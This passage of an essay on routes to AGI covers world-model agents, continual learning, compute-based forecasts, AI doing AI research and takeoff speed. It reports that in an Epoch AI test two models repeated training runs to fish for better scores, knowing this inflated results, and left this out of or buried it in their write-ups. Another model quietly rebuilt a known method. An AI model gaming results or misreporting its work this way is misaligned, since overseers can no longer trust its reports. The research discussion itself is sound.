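2. It predicts the total reward over the next few steps, which is easier than predicting the exact frame in which a point will arrive.
3. It re-plans old experiences with its current model, because the moves it made an hour ago came from a worse player.

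Removing the first did the most damage. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), the general advantage of a learned world model is that the agent needs the real game only to make the model accurate and can do the rest of its practice inside the model.

The median matters because a few games can inflate the mean. STORM, a world-model agent from 2023, had a mean of 127% but a median of 58%, so it was well below the human in most games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* compares world-model agents with medians of 13% to 58%. Most of these agents also train a separate model for each game. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110.4% with a single model for the whole benchmark, slightly below the 114.2% it reports for a rerun of STORM.

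These agents use more computation to learn from less data. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* introduces EMERALD, an agent that spent 17 hours on a graphics card learning from under two hours of Breakout. One competitor took 75 hours. The extra computation would be worthwhile for a robot that breaks when it falls. But Atari games have scores, simple physics and a handful of buttons, and nobody has shown a similar reduction in data for ordinary professional work. EfficientZero's method also comes from game-playing AI, so it doesn't particularly support copying brain circuits.

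### Flapping Airplanes

The largest bet on data efficiency alone is Flapping Airplanes, which the brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded with Aidan Smith in late 2025. The company thinks people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. To close the gap, it is willing to change the loss function or even give up gradient descent. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims for a more modest 100-fold reduction in data and for models that learn continuously.

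Flapping Airplanes has no product, but it raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Its work includes rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector says that even 10% more performance per chip would be extremely valuable, which is probably true, but faster chips would not show that a model can learn from less data. The evidence for that is still the human brain, plus smaller gains like those at Stanford. A fair early test would be a model that reached GPT-3's ability after training on a thousandth as much text, none of it written by larger models.

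### Why released models stop learning

According to Fellous and colleagues, a language model has only two time scales of learning, a long and expensive training and then use, which leaves the weights unchanged. Developers have practical reasons to freeze the weights. One set can serve thousands of users at once, while a private copy of a trillion-parameter model for each customer would take up about a terabyte, at one byte per parameter. Safety tests cover only the version tested. If the model kept learning from users, they could teach it falsehoods, and one customer's secrets might appear in another's answers.

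The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins an old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed it in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first. The reason is that both tasks use the same weights. A small training step on task $B$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the error on task $A$ by about

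$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B.$$

Learning $B$ improves $A$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, makes $A$ worse if they point in opposite directions, and leaves $A$ unchanged if they are at right angles. Mixing old examples in with the new ones prevents most forgetting, and the brain may do something like this when it replays memories during sleep. However, storing and replaying everything becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows.

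Fellous and colleagues say that attempts at continual learning degrade a language model's original training. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* is more optimistic. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, and pretraining also reduces forgetting. The knowledge often survives in the earlier layers, so retraining only the output layer recovers it. Language models already go through several very different kinds of training in turn, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Forgetting therefore seems to be a problem that developers can reduce rather than an inherent limit of neural networks.

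### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, which means that earlier learning makes new learning harder. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta (2024) tested this by training a network on thousands of small tasks in a row. In each task, the network had to distinguish two kinds of object from the image collection ImageNet, with 1,200 pictures for training and 200 for testing. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those in the output layer. Early on it classified 89% of the test pictures correctly, but by the 2,000th task its accuracy had fallen to 77%, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Each test covered only the current task, so the drop came from a reduced ability to learn rather than from forgetting earlier tasks.

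In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. Its final accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated four-legged robot trained with RL also got worse over time when the researchers kept changing the friction of the floor.

Many of the networks' units had stopped responding to anything, and the weights had grown large. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of how useful each hidden unit is:

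$$u_i \leftarrow \eta u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's activity, $w_{ik}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\eta$ now sets how slowly the score changes. A unit that is mostly inactive, or whose outgoing connections are weak, gets a low score. Occasionally the algorithm replaces one of the lowest-scoring units with a new one. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not affect the network's output at first, and it cannot be replaced until it has had time to become useful. With 512 units in a layer and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, the algorithm replaces a unit about every 200 steps. This was enough for the network to keep learning through 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

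In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, but the 2024 experiments do not show that. They measured whether the network could learn the newest task, or all tasks together, and replacing units does not by itself preserve what the network learned earlier. Loss of plasticity may also be milder in large models. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, common techniques such as layer normalisation and weight decay reduce it, and some researchers attribute it to abrupt switches between tasks. Still, the remedy is useful outside these experiments. BBF, a 2023 Atari agent that reached roughly human scores without planning in a world model, periodically resets part of its network for much the same reason.

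### Letting language models keep learning

The simplest method leaves the model's weights unchanged. Most chat products let the model write notes about a user and read them later, and an agent can search a store of old documents. Other systems compress a long document into a small set of stored activations, which the model can reload instead of rereading the text.

Changing the weights is riskier. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it could previously answer. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its score by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network, cut it by 71%. The team's method stores knowledge in millions of memory slots and changes only those that the new facts activate much more than ordinary text does. With this method, the model learned the new facts equally well and its score fell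 by 11%.

A model may also need to rework what it reads to learn from it. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model short passages to learn, then asked about them without showing the text. Training directly on a passage raised the share of correct answers only from 32.7% to 33.5%. They then used RL to teach the model to write its own study notes, such as the implications of each passage, and training on those notes raised the score to 47.0%. But as the model studied more passages one after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

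Two recent methods make the updates faster. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (February 2026) trains a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA add-on from it. Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues (2025) let a model keep training on the text it is reading, which compresses the text into its weights. Their 3-billion-parameter model used long texts about as well as an ordinary transformer and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at finding exact details. The weight changes last only until the end of the text.

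Cursor already updates a deployed model from experience. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, and in 2025 Cursor described training it by RL on which suggestions users accept and releasing new versions several times a day. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so it has little need to learn from small amounts of data. Every user gets the same weights.

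All of this differs from how an expert learns. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may then understand the old ones better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this kind of cumulative learning as the weakest point of current language models. Few tests measure cumulative learning, and the Berkeley doctoral student Parth Asawa complains that researchers talk about how smart agents are but not about how much the agents learn.

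### Learning to run a restaurant

A new owner of Byrnes's restaurant orders too much fish in the first month and has too few waiters on Fridays. By the second year, she can tell from the first hour of an evening whether to send a cook home. She learned this by running the restaurant, whereas the RL route starts with other people's records or a simulated restaurant. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that building skills into models beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

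An AI manager could write down facts such as that one supplier delivers late on Mondays, which make up much of what the owner learned. A long context also helps, but only for a while. If orders, messages and receipts came to 20,000 tokens a day, they would fill a million-token context in 50 days. An AI could also use the restaurant's records to build a simulator and practise at night. That would work better for staffing and stock than for a new menu, which only real diners can judge.

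Copies of a model can share experience, which people cannot. If a restaurant owner takes three years to become good and a model needed 1,000 times as much practice, copies running 3,000 restaurants could get that practice in a year. This weakens Patel's dilemma, since a slow learner with many copies could still master common jobs. It would not help with the first restaurant of a new kind or with one company's private codebase. Training before deployment can also teach a model how to learn, as it did for DeepMind's AdA agent.

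Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that notes and context cannot replace what he calls "real" continual learning. No set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert. He imagines a model trained on data with no linear algebra, which is then given several textbooks on the subject. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and each idea takes some layers of processing. Because its weights have not changed, it must rebuild this understanding from scratch for every token it writes. Its own notes do not help, because it understands them no better than the textbooks. A student would struggle too, but her brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks the same page makes sense.

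One critic replied that models that reason in writing have no such limit on depth, because each token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A model could write an explanation suited to its own early layers, and its stored activations could then substitute for new weights. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain such explanations. Each token also carries little information, at most 17.6 bits with a vocabulary of 200,000. The critic agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought RL could teach later ones to pass, and doubted that automating AI research requires learning a whole new field this way.

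A real experiment comes close to this one. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who studied the same material. This is weaker evidence against Byrnes than it seems, because Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) found that almost all the benefit in such tests came from the translated examples, and very little from the explanations of grammar. The models were matching patterns more than learning a theory from a book. Kalamang also has nouns and verbs, like the languages the model had already been trained on.

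As of March 2026 nobody had run the linear algebra test. It would require training a model from scratch, and filtering all linear algebra out of the training data would also remove much of physics and statistics. A small model's failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might fail at any unfamiliar mathematics. The developer should therefore give the same textbooks to a second copy and let it update its weights as it studies. If only the second copy could solve problems that go beyond the books, Byrnes would be right that this kind of learning requires updating the weights.

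A cheaper test, based on the restaurant example, would start three copies of one model in the same unfamiliar business, with a year of real or carefully simulated work. The first would keep notes, the second would also practise in environments that AI builds from the records, and the third would update its weights from its own experience. If the first two level off while the third keeps improving, and the third also learns a second business faster, then notes and simulators are poor substitutes for updating weights from experience. If all three improve at the same rate, employers will have little reason to care which method they buy. In a September 2026 discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Millidge named unsolved continual learning, together with poor generalisation from training environments, as his default explanation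 if AI has not transformed the world by 2036. He thought such a failure unlikely, because RL already produces some of the generalisation needed.

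## Forecasts of which route will arrive first

Like most forecasts of AGI, Millidge's guess about 2036 depends on which route he expects to work. A forecaster who thinks scaling will be enough can extend today's trends, but one who thinks AGI needs a new method also has to guess when somebody will find it, which is much harder.

### A lifetime of computing

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to cover both cases with a single measure, the number of operations needed to train transformative AI. She defined transformative AI as AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She based her estimates on several quantities from biology.

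The lifetime anchor assumes a learning algorithm about as efficient as a child's. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, and an intelligent person takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}.$$

Cotra expected engineers to do worse than this, so she raised the figure about a thousandfold. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, reports that her full calculation gave a median of about $10^{28}$ and that she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. Her main doubt was that, if the anchor were right, several companies could already have afforded to train transformative AI, but none had done so.

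The evolution anchor assumes that finding a general learner takes as much computation as evolution used. Most animals with neurons have been tiny, so Cotra used a worm as the average ancestor. About $10^{21}$ worms, each performing $10^4$ operations a second, would together perform $10^{25}$ operations a second, or $10^{41}$ over $10^{16}$ seconds of evolution. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, objects that this estimate includes the animals' brains but not their environment. A developer using RL to repeat evolution would have to simulate both. If simulating each worm's surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as simulating its nervous system, the total would be $10^{44}$.

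Cotra put most weight on a third family of estimates, for a network somewhat larger than a brain, trained with the methods of 2020:

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, and $P$ is its number of parameters. $K$ and $\alpha$ describe how much more data a larger network needs. $H$ is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change in the network's behaviour helped. A horizon of about a second gives a median estimate near $10^{31}$ operations. A year has about 30 million seconds, so a one-year horizon raises the median to more than $10^{38}$. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Long horizons also make it difficult for developers to train today's models on month-long jobs.

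| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A learning algorithm like a child's | $10^{24}$, before her adjustment |
| Neural network | A brain-sized network and the methods of 2020 | $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ |
| Evolution | A search as long as the one that produced the brain | $10^{41}$ |

Researchers who take the brain-inspired route are betting on the first row of the table. From-scratch RL could fall in any row, depending on how much its designers build in.

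### How the anchors have fared

Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) examines where her forecast went wrong. He finds that she was close on how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall, but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but by Epoch AI's figures the improvement was about 200%, which means the same result takes a third as much computing a year later.

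Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate because a well-defined benchmark is easier to improve on than general ability. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like this benchmark. She also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

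Over such a large gap, small differences in the growth rate can change the forecast date by years. Training GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations. Suppose AGI needs $10^{35}$, or $10^{12}$ times as many. If effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's model implied, the gap takes 12/log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, to close, which gives a date of 2042. At the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI measured, it takes less than 12 years, which gives 2032. John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's fuller version of the model and got 2030.

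The corrected date is only as accurate as the target, which nobody can check before AGI exists. GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 20 of Cotra's lifetimes, and did not produce AGI, so the methods of 2022 learned much less efficiently than a brain. The lifetime anchor could still be right for a brain-like algorithm, but nobody has one to test.

Money is no longer much of an obstacle to testing a brain-inspired architecture. At the price per operation that Sapient paid to train HRM-Text, $10^{24}$ operations would cost about $1.5 million, which dozens of startups could afford. If the brain's algorithm is as efficient as the anchor assumes, the main obstacle is finding that algorithm.

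### How soon a successor might appear

Alexander returned to the question in May 2026 with *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. It addresses people who think language models cannot become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away. He accepts their premise for the sake of argument and asks how long the next big idea would take.

His tool is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Suppose the transformer will be the leading approach for $T$ years in total and has been so for $t$ years. If we happen to be looking at a random moment in its reign, the fraction $t/T$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within $x$ years if $T$ is at most $t+x$, which means that $t/T$ is at least $t/(t+x)$. The chance of this is

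$$1 - \frac{t}{t+x} = \frac{x}{x+t}.$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important successor within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so by the same calculation the chance of something equally important reaches 25% after a little over five years.

| Within | Successor as big as the transformer | Successor as big as deep learning |
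|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 25 years | 74% | 61% |

The formula uses only the current approach's age, so its reliability depends on whether the forecast is made at a truly random moment and on what counts as an equally important advance. Alexander's own list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. A forecaster in 1976 would also have had a nine-year-old approach and a 25% chance of an equal advance within three years, but the next one on the list was 34 years away. In 2014, when deep learning was four years old, the formula gave a 43% chance within three years, and the transformer arrived in 2017. Two cases are too few to show whether the formula is reliable.

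A different simple assumption gives a lower chance than Alexander's estimate. The gaps between 1967, 2010 and 2017 average 25 years. If such advances came at random at that average rate, the chance of one within three years would be 11%. Alexander thinks the true chance is higher than his estimate, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI is starting to help them. He could be right, but this is a judgement about research that doesn't follow from the formula.

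A successor as important as the transformer might also not be AGI, just as the transformer wasn't. If half of such advances would be enough for AGI, the 25% estimate falls to 12.5%. Developers would then need time to scale the new method. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, though Alexander argues that most of that time went into building computing capacity that already exists.

His conclusion still holds despite most of this. Even a 10% chance within three years is too high to assume that a missing idea puts AGI decades away. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related argument against Cotra, that AGI arrives early if either deep learning succeeds quickly or somebody finds something better. If current methods have a 40% chance of reaching AGI by some date, and everything else has an independent 25% chance, the chance that at least one does is 55% (1 − 0.6 × 0.75).

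### Do labs change method only when scaling stalls?

Alexander's second argument is that it may not matter whether language models can reach AGI. He thinks frontier labs won't risk anything else while adding computing power to these models keeps producing results. If scaling stops working, he expects the labs to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress to resume from the same point at about the same rate.

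Researchers don't always wait for a method to fail before developing a new one. Google put recurrent networks into Google Translate in late 2016, which greatly improved its quality, and Google researchers published the transformer the following June. OpenAI, by contrast, turned to reasoning models in 2024, at about the time it was having trouble with pretraining.

Transformer reports that DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world", and OpenAI's hiring of Shazeer was a similar step. Investors also backed AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes while scaling was still working. But although labs are researching such ideas, no frontier lab has committed its main model to one, and Alexander seems right on this narrower point.

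"A few months" is harder to believe, and one or two years seems a more reasonable guess. The shorter forecast requires a proposal that is nearly ready, but nobody has tested a brain-modelled language model at even ten times HRM-Text's modest scale. A lab would have to find out whether the design works with a thousand times as much computing, rewrite software that engineers have tuned to transformers for years, and perhaps wait for different chips.

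There is also little reason to expect the same rate of improvement afterwards. Byrnes points out that the LSTM and the transformer improved along different curves, and he expects the next change to be larger.

### Dates and probabilities

Most surveys about AGI cover when it will arrive, and few cover which route will produce it. The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is an exception. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When they answered, RL in simulated environments was a small part of training, so "current approaches" meant something different than it does now.

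Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They also expected AI to be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself as soon as 2028. Agents were already running their own training experiments in 2026, so the researchers seem to have been too cautious, at least about the near term.

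In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) when they expected AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the median answers, assuming that this happens this century, as 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI as defined here is a lower bar, requiring expert level in nearly all cognitive work, so the same people would presumably give earlier dates for it.

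Individual researchers say more about the route. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, Byrnes wrote that the next paradigm would come in "probably 5 to 25 years". He is sceptical of anything under five years given the current state of the research, but he doesn't rule out 2030, because language models went from nothing to GPT-4 in about five years and the next paradigm could skip much of the work, such as building data centres. Transformer quotes LeCun as saying, before he left Meta in 2025, that scaling language models alone will not get to human-level AI. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the age of scaling has given way to an "age of research again, just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

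The shortest forecasts come from people who extend current trends. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measures AI progress in time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself when its time horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months.

| Who | When | Forecast | Route |
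|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 3,000 AI researchers | 2023 | Even odds of AI doing every job by 2047 | Not asked |
| AAAI respondents | 2025 | 76% doubt that scaling current approaches is enough | Something more than scaling |
| Steven Byrnes | June 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years, or 2030 to 2050 | Brain-like AGI |
| Yann LeCun | 2025 | Scaling language models will not be enough | World models |
| Ilya Sutskever | Late 2025 | More research needed, with large computers | New ideas, unspecified |
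| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April and May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Not asked |
| Scott Alexander | May 2026 | 25% chance of a major new approach in 3 to 5 years | Either |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | About 50% that big ideas are missing | Current methods, perhaps with additions |
| AI Futures Project | Reported in 2026 | Self-improvement at horizons of weeks to months | Current methods |

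The people in the table disagree less than they appear to. Hassabis's missing idea might be a way for a pretrained model to keep learning after release, and a lab that added this would still be on the RL route. Sutskever also wants large computers. Of them all, only Byrnes expects a brain-like system that makes little use of today's models or their data centres. The chance that a brain-inspired design arrives first is therefore much lower than the 50% chance that something is missing.

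### The trend in 2026

A stall in scaling should show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale using their scores on more than 40 benchmarks, as Clark explains in a talk about AI progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had presented in September. Epoch AI reported a few days later that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with the new record. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months, but this one took about two. A single gap between two models is weak evidence that progress is accelerating, but it does show that progress had not stalled.

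The index is hard to reconcile with the later dates in the table, since another 14 points a year until 2050 would add more than 300 points to the record. Anyone who forecasts 2050 must expect progress to slow sharply or think the benchmarks leave out whatever AI still lacks. The second view is quite reasonable, because a benchmark tests a finished model on tasks that somebody can score. The index could keep rising for years while models still could not learn a job by doing it. For the same reason, the index doesn't help in judging Byrnes's forecast. He expects language models to keep getting more impressive and his own candidate to look useless until shortly before it overtakes them.

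Time horizons support the same conclusion as the index. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The horizon was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach a working month of 160 hours after 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months, in spring 2027, and three working months in late 2027. The AI Futures Project's threshold is therefore close if the trend holds and if AI can complete tasks of the same length in a real laboratory as reliably as it completes METR's.

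METR's own update gives a reason to doubt the second condition. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks with a checkable answer was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern from the way developers train these models, because RL works best where a program can check the result.

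### Could AI find the next method?

The choice between the routes would matter less if language models could invent their own replacement. Adam Marblestone told the publication Transformer that scaling does not have to solve continual learning directly, since a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be too hard for language models. Others in the field expect automated researchers within a year or two.

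Epoch AI tested a modest version of the idea in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The existing technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), came from a recent paper and has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

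On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and at equal running time the part that followed the rules achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

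Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still struggled to make its idea work. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results, and neither model matched the original.

This was one task, and a person with 3,000 GPU-hours and no colleagues might also have failed it. But SDPO is an improvement to RL on language models, and finding a replacement for the transformer or the learning rule of the cortex would be a much larger discovery, with far less written about it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome in two case studies, each of which gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

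AI does better at improving what already exists. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made a piece of graphics-chip code for the protein program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version. An expert thought the strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". The post contrasts such gains with deeper human ones, such as the Muon optimiser. Muon came from original research on how to update a network's weights and cut the time to train a small GPT from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

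In October 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz concludes that full self-improvement could be less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

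Together with OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks, this suggests that AI now speeds up work on current methods much more than it helps researchers replace them. That favours the RL route, but it could change quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved it, using a proof checker to confirm when they had succeeded. Researchers looking for the brain's algorithm have no such checker, but they can at least run a candidate and see whether it learns.

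### One gaming card or a data centre

The route also affects how much warning the world would get. Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like AGI could learn from scratch on about one consumer gaming card, with a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4 would be $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is a fiftieth of Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed would perform that many operations in 23 days.

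Byrnes also expects the last stretch of research to be short. He thinks it might take 0 to 30 person-years, such as 15 people working for two years, to get from a system that looks irrelevant to one that far exceeds people in essentially every field. He puts the calendar time at zero to two years. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes argues that a brain-like learner cannot acquire human knowledge by imitation, so most of the difficulty comes before it can do anything impressive. AlphaZero, for example, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player but very little more to surpass the best.

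The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a takeoff with a rough formula:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort put into improving the AI}}{\text{difficulty of improving it}}.$$

People who expect a fast takeoff on the RL route think AI systems doing research will increase the fraction's numerator faster than its denominator grows. Byrnes thinks the denominator will be small once somebody has the right algorithm, so progress would be fast even if only people did the research.

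The best reply is Greenblatt's comment on the essay. He argues that the first working version of a new method is usually inefficient, so somebody with a large cluster would get useful results from it at least a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and would probably combine it with language models. He also questions the AlphaZero comparison, noting that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. By his estimate, each tenfold increase in computing moved AlphaZero up by two to four standard deviations of human skill, but he expects it to move AI in general up by only about 1.2 at the level of the best people. Going three standard deviations beyond the best human would then take about 300 times as much computing, compared with 6 to 30 times at AlphaZero's rate.

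Greenblatt's account is more likely, because it matches how most technologies have developed and Byrnes gives little evidence for his figures beyond his reading of the neuroscience. But even a modest chance that Byrnes is right is serious, because most plans for governing AI rely on dangerous training being expensive. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Byrnes's system would take one five-hundredth as many. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train one once the method is known, and doubts that any government could stop researchers from publishing small experiments before then.

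On the RL route, the first system at each new level of ability needs a lot of chips, power and money, which inspectors can find. Later systems with the same ability need less computing, so they are harder to find. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, a result that takes $10^{25}$ operations today will take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ in five years, not far above Byrnes's figure. Rules based on computing can therefore give governments a few years to prepare for what smaller groups will be able to do.

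Byrnes argues that researchers have to work out how to make a brain-like system safe while it is still unimpressive, because it may go from there to superhuman within two years. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, those trying to replace language models, because they can present their work as the safer choice.

### Are pretrained models safer?

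Marblestone thinks the values a model picks up in pretraining are "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless", whereas the aims of an agent that learns only from reward depend on whether someone specified the reward correctly. Transformer points out that a badly specified reward, which made one agent drive a toy boat in circles, would be much more serious in an agent that manages a hospital or a power grid. Marblestone also says that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". Byrnes agrees, and expects brain-like AGI to be deceptive and indifferent to human life unless someone finds a new idea for its motivation.

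Marblestone's argument is strongest for a model trained with little RL, and developers are moving away from such models. Frontier models are no longer trained only on human writing, and each increase in RL gives reward more influence over what a model does. Pretraining has not prevented reward hacking. Sol and Fable 5 were both trained on an enormous amount of writing about scientific honesty, and their records show that they understood what they were doing when they inflated their results.

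Still, pretraining makes a model's reasoning easier for safety researchers to check than RL from scratch would. Sol and Fable 5 wrote their reasoning in English, and Epoch AI's staff caught them partly by reading it. An agent that learned everything from its own experience would not need to reason in a language people can read.

Brain-like AGI might have a different advantage. People also learn from reward, and most grow up caring about others, so some of the brain's innate drives must help produce kindness. Byrnes is trying to work out what those drives are and how a programmer could write them into a reward function. If he succeeds, a brain-like system could start with better values than an average of those in human writing. Nobody yet knows how to write such a function, whereas pretrained models with roughly human values already exist.
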